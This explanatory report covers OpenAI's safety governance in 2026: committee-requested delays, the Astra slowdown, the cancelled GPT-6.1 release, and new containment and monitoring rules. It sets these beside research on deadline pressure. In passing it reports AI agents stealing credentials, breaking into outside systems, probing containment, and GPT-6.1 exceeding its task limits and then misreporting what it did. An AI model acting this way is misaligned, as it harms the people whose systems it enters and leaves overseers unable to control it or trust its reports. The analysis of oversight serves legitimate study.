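Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, gave the only detailed public account of how the committee has used its power to halt a release. He testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for the answers had delayed the model. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said the company had not pushed back.

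Kolter was under oath, and a false claim about formal requests would be easy to disprove from the company's records. But he testified in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that its nonprofit still had some control. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. He testified in May 2026, so neither request can have concerned the Astra slowdown in August or GPT-6.1.

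Managers may have accepted the delays without pushback because they respect the committee, or because the delays were short. Directors may also avoid asking for things they expect managers to resist. A committee that had never faced resistance would be less tested than one that had overcome it. The informal delays are perhaps the better sign, because they suggest managers waited for the committee's final review even when it had not ordered them to.

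In its September critique, Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but doubted that part-time directors, apparently without staff of their own, could keep up with a company with so many incidents. OpenAI's nonprofit had meanwhile hired people for grantmaking and general operations. Without staff, the directors depend on the company's employees to tell them what is wrong with its models. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had the same difficulty.

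It is also unknown whether anyone told the SSC about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The critics want OpenAI to disclose when the committee has used its authority and to publish the board resolution defining its powers. They suggested that it do so in its first annual report on its mission, which its agreement with California and Delaware requires.

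Not For Private Gain's sharpest complaint is about the order of events in August. OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models out of its 2025 framework and planned to write them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, still without having updated the framework. Not For Private Gain wrote that the company was improvising protections such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption "at the moment of need".

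OpenAI can fairly answer that nobody could have written good safeguards in 2025 for a model that did not exist. Much of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. OpenAI had also slowed Astra's development while it worked, as the framework requires. But the company itself had chosen to set its safety standards before building the model, and it had a good reason, because managers who write a standard with a finished model waiting know exactly what the model can pass. The critics acknowledged that OpenAI recognised the problem on 18 August, when it announced a rewrite of the framework.

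### The rules of November

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. Its most important changes concern research, where both the July attack and the September incident began.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the network, the system stops the job automatically, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI's strongest models continually probe the containment for weaknesses. The company can also order a halt centrally, and the job's model output must stop within 35 seconds. Nine days earlier, it had introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI work, which OpenAI's *Safety* page lists among its announcements.

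The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. Agents may have been misbehaving for much longer by then, so the limit helps only if the company notices the misbehavior quickly. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model operates tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This closes a serious gap, as OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

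An automatic stop also ends the run if a model connects to the internet, so an engineer doesn't have to interrupt expensive work and defend the decision to a manager. Executives can still restart the run, but they have to do so deliberately. No check this simple would have caught the problem with GPT-6.1, because dishonesty about a task doesn't set off a network alarm. Catching that kind of problem still depends on testers and on the reviews that OpenAI requires between stages.

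OpenAI supports those reviews with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough, with evidence for each step. In September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Engineers understand reactors well enough to argue in advance about how they might fail, but AI developers keep finding unexpected abilities in their models. A safety case for a new model may therefore rest on assumptions that stopped being true during training.

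As far as is known, the chief executive still makes the final decision on a release under the new rules, but they give outsiders a closer view. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, named four organisations that would examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its terms cover conflicts of interest, disputes, publication and conversations with employees. Clear terms for those conversations would be valuable because OpenAI had dismissed three researchers weeks earlier over what they allegedly shared with an outside group.

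Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some restriction is reasonable at a company whose own agents have stolen its credentials. But the assessors' job is to evaluate, and without full access or the authority to stop anything, they have less power than the SSC.

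### The government's request over GPT-5.6

OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-5.6 by staging it, as the US government asked it to do in June 2026. No licensing law backed the request, so OpenAI could in principle have refused, but few companies would want to antagonize the government over a few weeks of sales.

Government officials are better placed than a developer to delay a release because they do not lose revenue when a model is late. They can also ask every developer for the same delay, so a company that agrees need not fall behind its rivals. In August 2026, however, the administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and companies did not know how long a review would take, who would conduct it or what the government hoped to learn. OpenAI itself decided to slow Astra that month, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the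 administration voluntarily.

Staging a release also protects people only from the version that customers use. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack during OpenAI's own testing, the month after the government's request. The other main model involved was unreleased, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the attack. The government's request was about customers, so it did not address the risk from internal testing.

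### Why OpenAI held back

The simplest explanation for the Astra decisions is that review worked. Testers found specific faults in GPT-6.1, researchers objected, and OpenAI cancelled a launch that was days or weeks away. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that this happened the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The company would presumably have liked to have a new model to discuss there. The August slowdown also followed from a threshold that OpenAI had published well before Astra existed.

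Fear of liability would explain many of the same facts. OpenAI was already facing Florida's lawsuit and a subpoena from 42 states, and its agents had broken into other people's systems. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reports that, at the time of the cancellation, the company was also apologising for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems. Releasing a model that ignored the limits of its task and then misreported what it had done would have strengthened the next plaintiff's case. OpenAI also had a political reason to cancel, since its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House event on AI the following day.

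But a company worried only about lawsuits would have had reason to drop GPT-6.1 quietly. Jain instead described the model's deception to a national newspaper, and a lawyer could now quote her to show that OpenAI knew its models might behave this way. Concern about liability may have made executives more willing to listen to their testers, but they still needed honest testing to learn that GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6.

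Pressure also came from OpenAI's own staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who held Jain's post before her, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The threat of departures, which brought Altman back in 2023, may have helped the people who wanted him to slow down in 2026.

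OpenAI also lost little by cancelling GPT-6.1, which is the best reason for caution about what the cancellation proves. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, and OpenAI had just launched two other models. GPT-6.1 was an improvement on GPT-6, which already led the field in several areas and which customers could keep paying for. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and had GPT-6.2 available by 17 November, so the decision set the company back by at most about seven weeks.

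OpenAI has said that pausing its training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It said this while arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to emphasise the harm, but stopping work on its best models very likely did set it back. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) described Anthropic as having pulled ahead over the previous year, with reported annualised revenue above $65 billion.

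The August slowdown is better evidence of restraint than the September cancellation, though the cancellation got more attention. When OpenAI slowed Astra, it had no model of that strength on sale, it was losing ground to Anthropic, and it stopped training as well as postponing a launch. The September decision shows more clearly that a specific test result can end a release. OpenAI has not yet had to cancel a flagship model with nothing comparable to sell. Freedman expected the length and strength of efforts at restraint to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

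## What research on deadlines and speaking up has measured

The best-documented cases are mostly ones in which something went wrong, because companies whose safety reviews go smoothly rarely attract lawsuits, leaks or newspaper investigations. These cases can show that a launch date left less time for a review, but not how often this happens or whether rushed products are more dangerous on average. Researchers have looked into how often it happens by interviewing people inside technology companies. The best measurements of how rushing affects safety come from medicines and workplace injuries, for which public agencies have kept records for decades.

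### Interviews inside technology companies

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, whose work included making AI products fairer or more accountable. Eleven volunteered to do this on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most often said that their organisations acted only when the press or the law forced them to. Some used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Employers usually judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue, so they got little credit for preventing harm.

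Rakova's team then presented early results at a machine-learning conference and asked 13 small groups to improve an imaginary company with these problems. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, from individual employees protected as whistleblowers to oversight committees, investors and board members. They thought it most important that nobody could overrule a decision to stop. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and nobody has tested whether such a veto works. If every employee had a veto that nobody could overrule, a company would probably release very little, so somebody would still have to decide whose objection counts.

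By 2023, some companies had added an AI review to their existing privacy and security reviews of products. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviewees could usually measure a problem, since this required little from the product team, but they had much less say over whether anyone fixed it. One scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, summarised the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That scientist's company had well-defined AI guidelines and release procedures.

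Participants who worked on generative AI at different companies said staff already knew about some of the faults that later dominated the news, but had not made fixing them a priority. Sometimes the product team had other goals, and sometimes people disagreed about how much risk was acceptable before they had seen how the public used the product. Lawyers had more influence than ethics staff. One participant said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling something a legal requirement.

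Ethics staff generally saw product managers as the decision-makers, and several thought they should be. But when Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, most saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior management. Some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One product manager described the incentive to launch: "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing". If testers think the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks someone else has approved the product, a known fault can reach the public without anyone having chosen to accept it.

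Smith's team also surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs. Only 14% had done adversarial testing (red-teaming). After controlling for company size and industry, the odds of doing it were 14.4 times as high among people whose employer had a generative AI policy. With committed leadership, the odds of each of the eight practices in the analysis were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 14.4 times the odds is not the same as 14.4 times the probability. Suppose 3% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.03 ÷ 0.97 = 0.031. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of 0.45, which is a probability of 0.45 ÷ 1.45 = 31%, about ten times the original 3%.

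That would still be a very large difference, but it doesn't show that writing a policy causes more testing, because a company that already tests its products is also more likely to write a policy. All the answers were self-reported, and Google funded the research. Just under half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and many worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail, so few were deciding whether to release a new AI model. Smith's team lists delaying a product among the actions that need support from management, but the survey's list of practices did not include delays.

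People who invent new techniques describe similar pressures. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies and found cultures that put innovation and speed first. With similar findings from about 100 interviews, the problem is unlikely to be confined to a few companies. However, Rakova, Ahlawat and Smith all found some participants through other participants' recommendations, which may have favoured people with strong views. None of the interviewers could check whether the products with weaker reviews later did more harm.

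### Five ways reviewers can lose influence

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to explain how reviewers can lose influence at companies that keep their formal review procedures. The comparison uses five mechanisms:

- Reviewers can give advice but lack the power to challenge a decision.
- Faster development leaves them less time.
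- Managers put speed and technical leadership ahead of ethical concerns.
- Engineering, legal, policy and other teams share responsibility, so nobody is clearly accountable.
- The company advertises its commitments without giving the people who look after them any authority.

This is a useful list of things to look for, but the comparison can't show that competition caused any of them. Frimpong worked alone from public documents and press reports, without interviews or internal records, and chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had a public controversy. A test would also need companies under little pressure, or the same companies in years of weaker competition. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI but still took Microsoft as a sign that well-developed review systems are at risk, so it is hard to see what a company could have done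 that would count against the theory.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Under a law passed in 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund the reviews, and in return the agency tries to decide within a set time. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

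In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. They then checked whether drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, more often than drugs approved at other times.

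The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the original study, 14% of near-deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. After the correction, the figures were 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings, said the FDA had missed many itself, and put the raw data online.

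The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. The new percentages imply that about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 other drugs had a severe problem. At the other drugs' rate, only about four of the 88 near-deadline drugs would have had one, so the finding depends on roughly nine additional drugs. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.5 for the ratio between the two rates. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the effect could be fairly small or very large.

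### Why a deadline resembles an experiment

Drug review deadlines come close to an experiment that no regulator would allow, in which researchers pick half of all new drugs at random and rush their reviews. This is because a drug's deadline depends on when the company applied and what kind of review the drug is getting. Without a deadline, reviewers might finish reviewing similar drugs in the ninth, eleventh or thirteenth month. A ten-month deadline moves some of the later decisions forward, so approvals cluster just before it. Some of the drugs in that cluster will have had less scrutiny than they would have had without the deadline.

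Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, expected drug reviewers to make more decisions just before the deadline than earlier in the review, just after the deadline, or at the same point in reviews conducted before deadlines existed. They found this cluster of decisions, and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among the drugs in it.

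Drugs approved near the deadline could look worse even if nobody hurried, because complicated drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to turn out dangerous. Drugs approved just after the deadline help test this explanation because they should be at least as complicated. If they have fewer problems, complexity is a poor explanation. Drugs approved before 1992 provide another comparison, because reviews that took just as long then were not rushed to meet a deadline.

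Other confounders are harder to remove. Rare side effects are more likely to show up in a drug that millions of people take, and an older drug has had more time to accumulate warnings. Reviewers also choose which difficult drugs to approve in time and which to hold back, so drugs are not randomly assigned to approval before or after the deadline.

Epidemiologists have a formula for how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result on its own. For a threefold difference, it gives

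3 + √(3 × 2) = 5.4.

For example, complexity could account for the whole gap if complicated drugs were 5.4 times as common near the deadline and 5.4 times as likely to have a severe problem, which would make it a very strong confounder. But if the true ratio were 1.4, the bottom of the confidence interval, the same formula would require both figures to be only 2.1, which is much easier to believe.

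In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis omitted confounding factors and contained data errors. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written a letter responding to the 2008 study. The critics had a reason to defend the agency, but Carpenter had already conceded some mistakes, so their complaint about the data can't be dismissed as self-interest. The association between deadlines and later problems is fairly well supported, but researchers still dispute how much of it the deadlines caused. Carpenter's team accept that deadlines could do more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

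To illustrate when a deadline matters, they give the example of a dean who allows professors 30 minutes to grade each term paper. The rule has little effect on a professor who already takes 15 minutes, but one who usually takes an hour may grade less well. OpenAI defended its one-week test of GPT-4o by saying, in effect, that its testers had needed no more than a week. To check such a claim, researchers would need to know how long similar tests take when no launch date has been set.

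Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that the damage happens late in the review, when officials should be settling warning labels and plans to manage the drug's risks. This part of the research probably applies best to AI, because testers who have found a danger still need time to build and test safeguards against it. The pressure may also be greater at an AI company, where reviewers often can only advise, than at the FDA, a public agency that can refuse approval. But a company can withdraw an online model within a day or so, which limits the harm from a bad decision.

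### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

Financial analysts' earnings forecasts are another kind of target for listed companies. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel (2017) compared those forecasts with the injuries and illnesses that workplaces reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or only just beat their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

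The comparison works because companies that land right on the forecast are more likely to have strained to reach it. Busy years that raised both earnings and injuries would not explain the difference, because the companies that beat their forecasts comfortably did not have the most injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found signs that the strain reached employees at companies that just met their forecasts, through heavier workloads and cuts to spending that managers could put off. Companies report their own injuries, so managers under pressure may have left some out, which would make the true difference larger.

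These percentages can't be transferred to AI, because a factory's injury rate reflects thousands of small decisions over a year, while a release review ends in one large decision. The same mechanism could still affect a testing team, whose work costs money this quarter and may prevent a loss much later. The case studies alone could make the danger look greater than it is. Pressure raised injury rates moderately across many companies, and most of the companies that just met their forecasts presumably had no disaster.

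Caskey and Ozel found a stronger link at companies where fewer workers belonged to unions. This may be because unions make it safer for employees to complain, though other things unions do, such as bargaining over workloads, could also explain it.

### Why employees keep quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the idea of organisational silence in a theoretical article in 2000 to explain why whole workforces, and not only timid individuals, keep known problems from their managers. They argued that managers who dislike negative feedback, and who think employees are self-interested or that dissent is unhealthy, tend to make decisions centrally and ask for few opinions from below. Employees watch what happens to people who speak up and discuss it with each other. They may come to agree that raising a problem is pointless or dangerous, and new colleagues learn this from them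 without testing it.

In a 2003 follow-up study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from various industries, and 85% said they had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common fear was that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. Forty people are too few to establish how common silence is, and an employee who kept quiet once may have spoken up many other times.

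The interviews at technology companies contain some evidence of the same behaviour. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes narrowed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse anything larger. Rakova and colleagues heard that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic". One product manager told Smith and colleagues that leaders who insist on care free everyone else "to say the thing they're worried about".

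When reviewers keep concerns to themselves, the number of objections is also a poor measure of safety, and it may rise once a company starts to listen. An outside researcher could get a better measure by asking reviewers anonymously, before each launch, whether they would release the model, and comparing their answers with their formal reviews.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had stiffened in the cold. The launch took place a few degrees above freezing, after a very cold night.

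The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against the launch in a telephone conference with NASA. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it. During the break, a senior Thiokol executive told the company's head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then voted to launch, without the engineers. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

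The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. This became the usual account of the accident, in which managers under schedule pressure overruled engineers who knew better.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected much of it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the important decisions had come years earlier and that the engineers had helped make them. The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they analysed it, decided that a safety margin remained and recommended flying again. Later shuttles came back safely with more damage, and the engineers treated each safe return as evidence for their analysis. By 1985, they expected damage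 that would have alarmed them in 1981. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

She also disputed the idea that NASA's managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Many were engineers, and she found that they had followed the agency's rules. NASA expected recommendations to rest on numbers, and by that standard the case for delay was weak. The proposed limit of 53°F came from a single flight, and gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. In her account, schedule pressure had already shaped what everyone considered normal work, so nobody had to consciously decide to put the schedule first.

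The data for a stronger case existed. The commission later found O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Nobody presented the full record this way during the call. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the earlier flights to estimate at least a 13% chance of catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F, and about 2% at 60°F. With that analysis, the engineers could have answered NASA's demand for numbers.

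Vaughan explains the years of accepted damage better than she explains the last half hour. Thiokol's head of engineering testified that the company normally had to prove that a launch was safe, but that evening had to prove that it wasn't. The managers also excluded the engineers from the final vote, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had simply found the evidence weak. The two accounts are compatible, since four years of safe flights with damaged O-rings would have made overruling the engineers seem much less reckless.

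An AI company could normalise a fault in much the same way, by accepting it in one model because no harm followed and then using that model as the standard for the next. Another example may be Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car, which one investigator attributed partly to how well things had been going. AI developers may also get less warning than NASA, which recovered the boosters after nearly every flight and could look at the O-rings. A company may never hear about most of the harm its chatbot does.

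Studying disasters is a poor way to measure how dangerous normalisation is, however, because engineers in every field accept unexpected results after analysing them, and usually nothing terrible happens. To learn how often accepting them goes wrong, researchers would need to follow many known faults from release to release, including the harmless ones. In AI, they could do this if companies ran the same tests on every model and published each result with the pass mark that applied at the time. A pass mark that loosened after each uneventful release would be a warning sign.

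### How to run the same tests on AI releases

Some launch dates depend on events unrelated to a model's safety, such as an annual developer conference. Researchers could look for a cluster of releases just before these events and check whether those models later had more problems. Conferences are an imperfect test because companies may save their most important models for them, and those models have more users who can encounter problems. A rival's surprise launch would be a better test because a company can't choose which of its models are under review that week.

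To make the comparison, researchers would need four kinds of information:

- the dates when reviewers received the final version, when managers set the launch date and when the company approved the release
- the reviewers' own recommendation, before anyone edited it
- the models that the company delayed or cancelled, as well as those it released
- later problems with each model, adjusted for its number of users and time on the market, and counted by people who don't know how long the review took

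System cards describe tests and safeguards but generally leave out the first two. The incident reports that California now requires could help with the last, but they cover only critical safety incidents. After more AI developers go public, researchers could also repeat Caskey and Ozel's comparison using model failures instead of injuries.

The small number of releases also makes this difficult to study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Carpenter's, 15% against 5%, researchers would need about 140 models in each group. Five companies that each released six major models a year would take more than nine years to release all 280. Studying a more common problem would be much easier. If 45% of hurried releases and 15% of the others needed an emergency fix, about 33 in each group would be enough. Researchers could also include routine updates, like the one that made GPT-4o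 flatter its users, which companies release far more often than new models.
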